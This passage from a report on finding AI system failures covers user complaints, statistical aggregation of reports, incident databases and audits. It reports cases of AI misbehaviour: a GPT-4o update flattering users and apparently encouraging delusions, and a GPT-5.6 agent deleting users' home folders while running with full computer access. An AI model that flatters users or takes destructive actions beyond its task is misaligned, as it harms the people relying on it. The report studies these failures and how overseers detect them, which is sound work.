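Users could easily report OpenAI's fault because it reached everyone within two days and a screenshot could show it. Anyone who doubted the complaints could type in a silly idea and see whether ChatGPT called it brilliant. The misrouting was harder to demonstrate because a bad answer from the wrong server looked like any other bad answer, and a sceptic who tried the same question would usually get a good one.

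Anthropic had changed the effort setting deliberately and heard complaints soon afterwards, but it took weeks to accept that users preferred the old setting, so the 34 days don't really reflect a delay in detection. By contrast, it removed the word limit within four days because it was already investigating complaints and running broader tests.

Most of these complaints also depended on a comparison with earlier behavior. A programmer who had used Claude Code daily since January could tell that it had become more forgetful, but someone who first tried it in April might have assumed it had always been like that. Users are therefore likely to be better at noticing a sudden decline than a fault that has been there since launch.

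User reports also depend on someone watching the tool's output. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who observed that a drop in quality is obvious when a person is working with the tool, but can stay hidden in an automated process until "3 tasks downstream".

### Stories of delusion

Around the time of the late-April GPT-4o update, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged "spiritual delusions". Many of the cases had begun weeks earlier, so the update could not fully explain them. Major national magazines later covered the subject, but OpenAI responded more slowly and less decisively than it had to the model's flattery.

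Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that the way the complaints spread was partly responsible. Posts about flattery were often funny or outrageous, and people on X liked and reposted them in large numbers. The likes and reposts were a crude form of aggregation, because they showed that many people had met the same fault and agreed that it was a fault. The accounts of delusions were long, and each described one person's crisis, which readers could more easily attribute to that person's circumstances.

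Virality therefore favours faults that affect many people and are quick to demonstrate, which are not necessarily the most harmful. The two cases do not show how much difference virality made, because the problems also differed in difficulty. OpenAI could undo an update in a day, but it had no simple way to undo harm that had built up over weeks of conversation. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their explanation as speculation.

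In May 2025 OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-release checks, and in October 2025 it published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. By September 2026 the GPT-6 Astra System Card, OpenAI's safety document for that model, included mental health tests with simulated users designed to be difficult. A simulated user, unlike a single prepared question, can respond to what the model has just written. The document also has a section on how often the model invents facts in cases that users had flagged, so OpenAI now uses some complaints in its tests.

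### When the complaint is wrong, or only partly right

Users often say that a chatbot has become worse when its developer can find no fault. The Decoder reported that, after complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, an Anthropic employee said that an investigation had found no widespread issues and that the company had not changed the model or the system that ran it. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer and blogger Willison found the August 2025 bug notable because such complaints so often turn out to be unfounded.

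Habituation could explain why users complain about a product that hasn't changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports a theory that people are impressed by a new model, their expectations rise, and they begin to notice flaws that were there all along. The same theory circulated during the Claude Code complaints of 2026, when the faults were real. Developers can't use the theory to tell whether a particular set of complaints is due to habituation.

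In October 2025, OpenAI investigated several weeks of complaints about Codex, its programming tool. Neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. For a week, a dedicated group proposed causes and tested them one by one, while OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers used. Engineers also improved the feedback command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. They began sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

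*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault but several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex differently. More of their sessions had become so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, and its performance fell each time. Those users were getting worse results, though much of the cause was how they now used the tool.

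OpenAI's engineers missed a fault during their week-long investigation, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user who writes as johnzfitch. The fault was in a security measure that ran whenever Codex started, and the account dates its first release to 1 October 2025. The user reported it 99 days later, on 8 January 2026, with the cause, instructions for reproducing it and measurements, and a fix followed the next day. A developer's failure to find a fault is therefore only moderate evidence that the users were mistaken.

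Google's Gemini is a more recent and still unresolved case. In November 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported the results of a poll by the technology site Android Authority. The poll received over 1,200 votes, more than 60% for the view that Gemini had become worse in recent months and just under 20% for the view that it had not. Readers chose whether to vote, and those with a complaint had more reason to. The poll recorded readers' impressions and did not compare Gemini's earlier and current answers, so it cannot show whether Gemini had developed a fault or readers had grown used to it.

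A few specific reports can be more useful than hundreds of votes. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated what its Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, called "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened mostly when users had given the model full access to their computers without the usual protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model would try to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly delete the user's home folder. Nobody had to show that deletions were becoming more common, because a missing home folder is plainly a failure.

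### Who pays until someone finds the fault

When a developer relies on user reports, its customers suffer the failures first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions during the decline and some said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, Nolan writes. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. The lost-reasoning bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, and Anthropic reset everyone's usage limits on 23 April. The reset restored some use of the tool but did not repair any bad code customers had already accepted.

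Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, whereas Anthropic's 3% came from one test of one change, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Kennedy was most concerned about inexperienced programmers, who might not notice the flaws and could put "serious defects" into working software. Programmers who did not notice the flaws would be affected by them but unable to report them.

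Developers usually defend themselves by saying, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o episode, that they cannot predict every issue and that real use helps them spot problems. This is a good defence for the lost-reasoning bug, which passed many layers of checks and appeared only after a user had left a session idle for an hour.

Only users could have found some of these faults, but the companies could have found others themselves. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it, and it overrode the testers who felt that something was wrong. Anthropic found the harm from its word limit when it ran a broader set of tests, which it could have done before release. After the 2025 bugs, it decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use, to catch errors like the misrouting.

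Anthropic now plans to release risky changes to Claude Code gradually. This exposes fewer people to a fault but also produces fewer complaints, so it protects other users only if the developer measures something that would reveal the fault. The misrouting bug affected 0.8% of requests, much like a small release, and ran for about three weeks before Anthropic opened an investigation. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on a small group first, and those users liked the flattery.

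## What a pile of reports can prove

Complaints can rise without any change in the failure rate, for example when a company gains customers or makes complaining easier. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three quantities that a raw count mixes: how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often each use does harm. Only the last is a failure rate. A count can still be good evidence of a fault if someone knows roughly what it would have been without the fault.

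### Two complaints among 300

The hypothetical system described earlier failed 1,000 times a day but got only two reports a day. Suppose the company also gets 300 complaints a day about other things, such as prices and forgotten passwords. The fault raises the daily total from 300 to 302.

Daily totals also vary by chance. If people complain independently of each other and at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the total (its typical distance from the average) is the square root of the expected number. For 300 complaints that is about 17, so nobody would notice two more. Over a longer period the fault becomes easier to see, because the excess grows in proportion to the number of days and the random variation grows only with its square root. After T days the excess is 2T and the standard deviation is √(300T). A fairly strict threshold for an alarm is three standard deviations,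 which chance alone would exceed about once in 740 tries. The excess reaches it when

2T = 3 × √(300T), so T = 9 × 300 / 2² = 675 days.

If someone sorts the complaints by subject, and both extra reports fall into a category that normally gets one complaint a day, such as "invented a quotation", then T = 9 × 1 / 2² = 2.25, and the excess reaches the threshold in two to three days. (The square-root rule slightly underestimates the wait when numbers are this small. An exact calculation gives about four days for an equally rare result.) Accurate sorting matters because the wait is inversely proportional to the square of the number of extra reports in the category. If staff misfile one of the two each day, the wait rises from about two days to nine.

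These figures hold only if reports are independent and the background rate of complaints is steady. If each angry post prompts nine other people to write in, complaints arrive in bunches of ten, the variance is ten times as large, and the 675 days become 6,750, or more than 18 years. A 0.7% increase in customers would also add two complaints a day without any fault. Few companies' customer numbers stay that stable for 675 days, so in practice the unsorted total would never reveal this fault.

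Sorting reports into categories can produce false alarms. If someone checks 300 categories each day, at least one will show a one-in-a-thousand fluke on about a quarter of days. Different organisations may also choose different categories. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting incidents does not by itself reduce risk, and that finding trends across many of them requires a common classification and reporting system.

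### Comparing a group's reports with its size

Another way to sort complaints is by who sent them. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a method that uses individual reports to find out whether a system harms some groups more than others.

The analyst first lists the groups, which can overlap, and finds each one's share of everyone who has dealt with the system. The analyst also chooses a number β (beta), which sets how over-represented a group must be among the reports to cause an alarm. If a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants and β is 1.75, the test raises an alarm only if there is convincing evidence that the group sends more than 17.5% of the reports. The analyst updates the test for every group each time a report arrives.

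The remaining step is to get from reports to harm. A group with 10% of the applicants and 17.5% of the reports sends 1.75 times as many reports per person as the average. Its members may suffer more harm, or they may send more reports for the same amount of harm, including mistaken ones. Let b be the largest factor by which the group's reports per harm could plausibly exceed the average. Then

relative risk ≥ β / b,

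where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the whole population's. If b is 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so members of the group suffer harm at least 40% more often than average.

With this method, the analyst doesn't need to know the reporting rate. It could be 1% or 50%, as long as it does not differ too much between groups. But the analyst has to get b from a source other than the reports. If the group might report twice as readily as average, b is 2 and the same evidence shows only that the relative risk is at least 0.875, which is no evidence of extra harm.

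The absence of an alarm proves much less than an alarm does. A group that suffers twice as much harm but reports half as readily will send exactly its expected share of reports. Because the method compares each group with the average, it also cannot detect a fault that affects every group equally, as the flattering GPT-4o update may have done.

The groups need not be demographic. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, to find a badly made batch. An AI company could similarly group complaints by server. In the earlier illustration of Claude's misrouting, a fault in 0.8% of requests added only eight complaints to the usual 100 or so. If the company had recorded which server handled each conversation that led to a complaint, it would have seen that 0.8% of the traffic was producing about 8% of the complaints.

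### Testing after every report

Analysts usually design a statistical test for a single look at the data. If they repeat it after every report, they will eventually get a false alarm, because each look adds another chance of one. A sequential test requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false one below a chosen limit, α (alpha), however many times the analyst looks.

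One of the tests that Dai, Gradu and colleagues use works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each report arrives, that the next person to report will belong to a particular group. After report number t, the gambler's wealth is

W(t) = W(t−1) × [1 + λ × (x − βμ)].

Here μ is the group's share of the population, and x is 1 if the person who reported belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The bet size λ is between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it using earlier reports. In the loan example, βμ is 0.175. If λ is 1, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.825, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825. On average, the gambler breaks even if the group sends exactly 17.5% of reports and loses money if it sends fewer. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the group sends more than 17.5%.

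By Ville's inequality, a gambler with no advantage has at most a 1 in k chance of ever turning $1 into $k. The method runs one such game for each group and raises an alarm when any gambler's wealth reaches the number of groups divided by α, the limit on the chance of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% limit, the threshold is $290.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues also tried two tests that count the group's reports and raise an alarm when the count is far enough above what β allows. The strict version keeps to the false-alarm limit however few reports there are. The approximate version uses a smaller margin and is faster, but its guarantee holds only once many reports have come in. All these tests tend to raise an alarm later for a small group than for a large one that is equally over-represented.

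### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

The researchers tried the method on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run jointly by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration. Patients can report problems after a vaccination, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. In early 2021, doctors published case studies of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analyses of reports and health records showed that the risk was highest in young men.

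Dai, Gradu and colleagues went through the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They used government figures to work out each group's share of vaccinated people. Those figures gave age and sex separately, so the researchers estimated the share who were men aged 18 to 29, for example, by multiplying the share who were men by the share aged 18 to 29. In every version of the test, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to trigger an alarm. The table gives the number of reports it took and the date in 2021.

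| β | Approximate counting test | Strict counting test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 74 (31 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |

The result for boys aged 12 to 17 came next, after 241 to 612 reports, between 8 May and 6 June. Regulators had not authorised the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

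This is an impressive result, but the researchers chose myocarditis already knowing it was a real problem. They suggest that the early case studies could have led an administrator to look at it. Without that hint, someone might have had to watch 1,000 conditions in 29 groups, and the gambler would have needed $290,000 instead of $290. Because his wealth grows by multiplication, that would take only a little over twice as many reports. The bigger problem would probably be the number of alarms with innocent explanations. For example, older people have more strokes than younger people whether or not they are vaccinated, so they would be over-represented in stroke reports.

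Myocarditis poses the same problem. The test compares young men with other vaccinated people, not with unvaccinated young men, so it can't show that the vaccine caused the inflammation. It also can't show how common the inflammation was. But investigators could have used it to decide which group to study. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that doctors at first discussed myocarditis as a problem among vaccinated people in general, and that breaking the VAERS reports down by age and sex could have identified the affected group sooner.

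### Simulated complaints about mortgages

A harder trial used US mortgage data from 2019. The journalists Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner had found large racial disparities in loan approvals, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues asked whether complaints from applicants could have revealed such disparities. No such complaints existed, so they simulated them from the records of 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

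The simulation covered three kinds of reporting behaviour. In the most helpful, rejected applicants with healthy finances complained 90% of the time and those with the worst finances 10% of the time. In another, every rejected applicant complained. In the least helpful, those with the worst finances complained most, so many complaints came from people the lender had reason to reject.

With β at 1.2, the betting test took an average of 403 to 638 reports to raise its first alarm, depending on the reporting behaviour. The groups it flagged had suffered harm at 1.65 to 1.70 times the average rate. With β at 1.8, the test took between 4,629 and more than 16,000 reports. The strict counting test, with the most helpful reporting, raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 trials.

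A fast alarm could also be misleading. With β at 1.6 and the least helpful reporting, the approximate counting test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had suffered harm at only 1.05 times the average rate. One group in that simulation sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the population did, and with b that high, a β of 1.6 guarantees nothing about relative risk. The betting test took 1,688 reports under the same conditions and found groups with an average relative risk of 1.71. Dai, Gradu and colleagues conclude that the betting test offers the best balance between speed and accuracy, and they advise starting with a low β and raising it, which the mathematics allows.

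The simulated applicants were also much more willing to complain than most real people. If only 1% of rejected applicants complained, 638 reports would require about 64,000 rejections. A large lender might have that many, but a landlord who screens a few hundred tenants a year would not.

In both trials, the researchers could also work out each group's share of the population, because government data showed who had been vaccinated and who had applied for a mortgage. Few AI systems offer comparable data. An outsider who collects complaints about a chatbot usually does not know how many of its users are over 65 or write in Spanish, and would need the developer to publish those figures.

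### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

City hotlines have the same difficulty as AI companies. If a hotline gets fewer reports of fallen trees from one neighbourhood than from another, that neighbourhood may have fewer fallen trees or fewer people who call. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) shows how to separate the two when several people report the same problem.

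The first report of a fallen branch shows that the branch is there. Later reports, until an inspector arrives, show how quickly people in that neighbourhood report a problem known to exist. The reporting rate is the number of later reports divided by the total time people had to make them. Suppose ten branches each lie in the street for five days after the first report, and people send 25 more reports about them. The rate is then 25 / (10 × 5) = 0.5 reports per branch per day. If people report independently and at a constant rate, the average wait before the first report is 1 / 0.5 = 2 days. The same assumptions also give an estimate of how many branches nobody reports. If a branch lies in the street for only five days, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

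Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this method to New York City's reports about street trees from 2017 to 2020, accounting for the type of problem and the condition of the tree. For a typical hazardous tree in poor condition, they estimated an average delay before the first report of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots or pavements, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as residents of others. In New York, reporting was faster where more residents were white, had degrees or had high incomes. Chicago also had large differences between neighbourhoods, but some of the social patterns were different. The researchers also checked the method using storms, because they knew roughly when those trees had fallen.

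These differences matter for the method of Dai, Gradu and colleagues, because they suggest that a b of 1.25 can be too optimistic. The duplicates could give a better figure, but only for problems that several people can come across separately. Liu and colleagues say that their method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Most chatbot errors are private in this sense, because only one person sees the wrong answer and can report it. Their method would suit an AI-written notice that gives every visitor to a website the same wrong telephone number, or a software bug that many users run into. It would fail if those users had read each other's posts before complaining, since their reports would no longer be independent.

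### Mass-produced complaints

People may also deliberately file false reports, either to make a company look bad or to hide a real problem. In the loan example, suppose the bank has received 1,000 honest reports, 100 of them from the group that makes up 10% of applicants. Someone could raise that group's share to 17.5% by adding 91 false reports in its name. Conversely, if the group had honestly sent 175 of the 1,000 reports, someone could bring its share back down to 10% by adding 750 false reports in other applicants' names. A sequential test protects against errors due to chance, but not against deliberate false reports.

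The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that passes complaints to financial companies, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, according to Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026). The agency blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reported in June that the agency had changed its complaint process in response. The agency may be right about the abuse, but the doubling alone does not show how much of the increase came from organised campaigns and how much from customers with new problems.

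The CFPB warns that the complaints in its *Consumer Complaint Database* are "not a statistical sample" of consumers' experiences, and advises readers to consider a company's size and market share. The database also leaves out complaints that the agency refers to other regulators, including those about banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so a small bank could have many unhappy customers but no complaints in the database. The agency publishes a complaint once the company confirms that the person is a customer, or after 15 days. This check may catch some invented complaints, but not a template that a credit repair firm submits for a thousand real customers.

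Until recently the public could also read many customers' own accounts of what had happened. The CFPB decided to stop publishing them, concerned that they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). They were one-sided, but they let outsiders look for patterns that the form's categories would not reveal. ProPublica's reporters had used them for several investigations, according to Jacobs (2026) in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*.

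Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this database with VAERS, whose staff look for side effects that appear unusually often. The CFPB's process concentrates on getting each customer a reply, and the researchers knew of no enforcement action or law that had resulted from analysing the complaints together. However, the CFPB says that complaints help it enforce the law, and academics who analysed them in bulk found worrying trends. A collection of complaints can therefore help individual customers and also reveal wider problems, if someone has the job of looking for patterns.

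### Databases of AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI systems of all kinds, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Volunteers send in articles for editors to review, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

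The entries also differ from user reports in what they describe. Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The harm came from the police's decision to use it, and the entry does not describe a particular mistake by the software. Adding up such entries gives a count of news events.

An incident also has to pass more filters than a user report. Besides noticing the harm and attributing it to AI, someone must record it and disclose it, and then the database's editors have to find the story and accept it as relevant. If half of the incidents were lost at each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Dramatic, English-language cases are much more likely to get through than a credit-scoring program that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country whose newspapers the editors do not read. *Safe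 by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event to report. None of its accounts came directly from a child; all came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

Mengesha and colleagues show that incident reports can fall far short of the number of incidents. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the US sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of how many people used chatbots, they put the number of such conversations at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

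They also estimated that the number of conversations in which people sought this support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of database entries rose sixfold. Chatbots were probably becoming safer per conversation, although someone who looked only at the entries would have concluded the opposite. Total harm still increased because many more people were using chatbots.

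These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. The response figures of 60% and 33% came from especially challenging conversations, so they are probably too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per use was falling, and a 10% chance that harm per use was rising. The remaining cases were too close to classify.

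The OECD's monitor has a simpler counting problem. It had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the subject. The monitor groups news stories in four-day windows, so it can count an article published a week after the first as a separate incident.

A possible solution is to look only at trends. If a database always misses 99% of cases, a doubling of its entries still indicates a doubling of cases. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons over time more reliable than absolute figures, provided the biases stay the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, gives reasons to doubt that they do. When AI gets more public attention, journalists report more incidents, and as AI becomes routine they may find each one less newsworthy. These changes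 could partly cancel out, but nobody can tell from the database whether they have.

Incident databases are more useful for showing what can go wrong than how often it does. Each confirmed case proves that a kind of failure is possible, and the number of confirmed cases is usually a safe minimum for the true total. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared 336 public records of failures by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, with an existing set of security tests. The tests covered only attacks, but the registry also included cases in which an agent did damage without an attacker. A developer could write new tests from such cases without knowing how common they are. Employees of a company that sells security products for agents compiled the registry, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest that could have affected which cases they collected.

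### The case for aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a mechanism they call aggregated individual reporting, in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could describe their experience at any time. An administrator would continuously combine the reports to find patterns in the system's behaviour, and would decide in advance which kinds of pattern require action. They know of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

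Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that combining reports makes the problems in them hard to dismiss. For example, the FairFare project collected pay data from many rideshare drivers, so it had statistics rather than one driver's anecdote about being underpaid. They credit the project with helping drivers to organise and with influencing legislation. They also argue that because people in a democracy can object to what a government does after the election, a "democratic" AI system should let the public object after its release, as well as advise on its design. This is a good reason to give people a way to report problems, but it does not make their reports more accurate.

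People disagree about how open a reporting channel should be. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) reviewed US reporting systems for medicine, transport and digital security. They warn that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports, and recommend that compulsory reporting of AI failures start with a short list of severe events. A short list keeps the number of background reports low, which can shorten the wait for a signal from years to days, as in the case of the 300 complaints. But it excludes failures that no one has thought of, so Gailmard and colleagues would also accept voluntary reports of less serious harms.

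Choosing who runs the reporting system involves a similar compromise. A developer knows when it released each update and can fix the system, but it may ignore unwelcome findings or keep them secret. An outside organisation can go to the press or the courts, but often knows little beyond what the reports contain. A hospital that buys an AI scribe, like the one whose doctors' comments revealed dangerous kinds of error, cannot rewrite the software, but it can change how its doctors use it and put pressure on the supplier.

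Dai, Raji and colleagues concede that reports are "a fundamentally-flawed source of data". People may try to manipulate the system, as they do when they flood a product with hostile reviews, and most people may never report anything. Posts on social media have similar limits. In a separate study of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, Dai and other researchers found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. An observer could have spotted this trend almost as it happened, but could not have told from the posts how many people used ChatGPT this way.

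Good evidence may not lead to action. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study of regretted videos, but never said whether it had changed its recommendations as a result. Outside projects often depend on grants and can disappear when the money runs out. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking Uber's payments to its drivers, won praise in 2021 but no longer exists.

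## Independent audits: access, sampling and independence

A user report depends on somebody noticing a failure, but an auditor can look for failures that nobody has noticed, such as the insurance chatbot's extra mistakes in Spanish, and can count them against a known number of uses. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that an auditor's findings may go to the company, the public or someone else, such as a regulator. Companies also audit their own systems, with better access than outside auditors but an obvious conflict of interest.

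### Who asks, what they ask and what they can see

A developer or deployer may invite an audit, or a law may require one, as New York City's does for some hiring software and the EU's does for the largest online platforms. Journalists, academics and customers also investigate systems without the developer's consent. An invited auditor can usually see more, but has to accept the company's terms about what to examine and what to publish. Uninvited auditors aren't bound by such terms, but may have little evidence besides the system's outputs.

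The auditor then needs a precise question. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts that the developer disputed this by applying a different test of fairness, calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their race.

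A program can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 100 people, 70% of those rated high-risk in each group reoffend, as do 10% of those rated low-risk, so the program is calibrated. It rates 70 people in group A and 20 in group B as high-risk. The high-risk ratings include 21 of the 48 people in group A who do not reoffend (44%), compared with 6 of the 78 in group B (8%). An auditor who asks only whether the program is "fair" could defend either answer, so she should choose her test and explain the choice before she sees the results.

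What she can find out also depends on her access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Put questions to the system and check its answers | How real customers use it |
| Logs | Draw a random sample of real use | Uses the company did not record, and what happened to people afterwards |
| Model internals | Examine the model's calculations and training | Harm that depends on who uses the model and how |
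| Staff and documents | Check how the company makes decisions and runs its safeguards | Anything the staff do not know or do not disclose |

Vadlamani and colleagues observe that outside researchers and users usually have only the public interface, while third-party auditors get partial access and a company's own teams have full access. They argue that no group has a complete view, because outsiders often see behaviour that does not appear in the company's controlled tests.

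Kim and colleagues developed a method that relies mainly on information from staff and documents. The assessor interviews everyone involved with a system, from managers to the people it affects, and compares their answers and the records with a list of good practices. The researchers call this "assurance" rather than auditing because it covers how people built the system as well as what it does. They tried it on a private company's tool for labelling documents and a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. In the trials, they found specific problems with both tools, but they did not test whether better procedures lead to fewer failures.

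### How many outputs an auditor has to check

With access to logs, an auditor can pick real uses at random. If the system fails in a share f of its uses and she checks n of them, her chance of meeting at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Each use has a 1 − f chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that all n uses are free of it is (1 − f)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault at least once, she needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) uses, or about 3/f when f is small. The last column below assumes she spends five minutes on each use.

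| Failure rate | Random uses needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 0.8% | 373 | 31 hours |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

The misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of one model's requests. At that rate, a random sample of 373 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer, and one person could read that many in a week. To have the same chance of finding a fault that occurs in one use in 100,000, that person would have to read for about 14 years.

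If an auditor finds no failures in n randomly sampled uses, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 uses without a failure, that limit is 0.3%, which for a service with a million uses a day could still mean up to 3,000 failures daily. Measuring how common a fault is takes a larger sample than finding it once. To estimate a rate of about 0.8% to within 0.2 percentage points, she would need about 7,600 uses.

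An auditor also has to recognise failures. If she recognises only half, she needs to check 748 uses instead of 373 to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.8% of uses. Finding no failures in n uses then shows only that the failure rate is below about 6/n, with 95% confidence. A misrouted Claude answer looked like any other poor answer, so she could easily have missed one. She may also mistake good answers for failures. If she does this 1% of the time, a sample of 10,000 uses with a 0.8% fault will give her up to 80 real failures and about 99 false ones.

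The formula assumes that each use is an independent draw. Claude's system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so 373 messages from a single user could all have missed the faulty servers. A better sample would be one message from each of 373 users, spread over the period in question.

Small groups need samples of their own. If 5% of the insurer's conversations are in Spanish, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 50 of them, and finding no failures in those 50 would leave a possible failure rate of up to 6%. The auditor could instead draw 500 conversations in each language. If she finds five failures in English (1%) and 20 in Spanish (4%), her sample's overall rate is 2.5%, which is too high for the insurer as a whole because half the sample is in Spanish. To get the rate for all conversations, she has to weight each language by its real share: 0.95 ×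 1% + 0.05 × 4% = 1.15%.

An auditor who has only the public interface has to write her own prompts, which are not a random sample of real use. If a chatbot gets 3% of her 1,000 questions wrong, its failure rate with customers could be lower, because they may ask easier questions, or higher, because they may leave out details the chatbot needs. But she can write prompts to test for faults she suspects. If she thinks the chatbot confuses two similar policies, ten questions about them might uncover a fault that would take 300,000 random conversations to find. Those ten questions would not show how often customers encounter the fault.

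### Publication and response

An invited auditor's right to publish depends on its contract, while an auditor who investigates without permission can publish anything the law allows. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses the most advanced AI systems. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes three levels of access and publication rights that Anthropic offers its evaluators. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator sees and must approve anything it publishes. At the middle level, the evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still remove certain kinds of information, but the evaluator can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

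METR is at the highest level. It has the same publication rights as evaluators at the middle level, and six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information is of a kind it can remove. The six do not see customer data or legally privileged material, and they see details of the models' architecture only with special approval. If customer data includes conversations, even this team cannot draw a random sample of what Claude tells users. The arrangement is better suited to judging how Anthropic manages risks than to finding wrong answers in ordinary use.

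Most audits of AI systems are not binding, though companies sometimes act on them. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence about the model persuaded it otherwise. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review.

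### The Epic sepsis model

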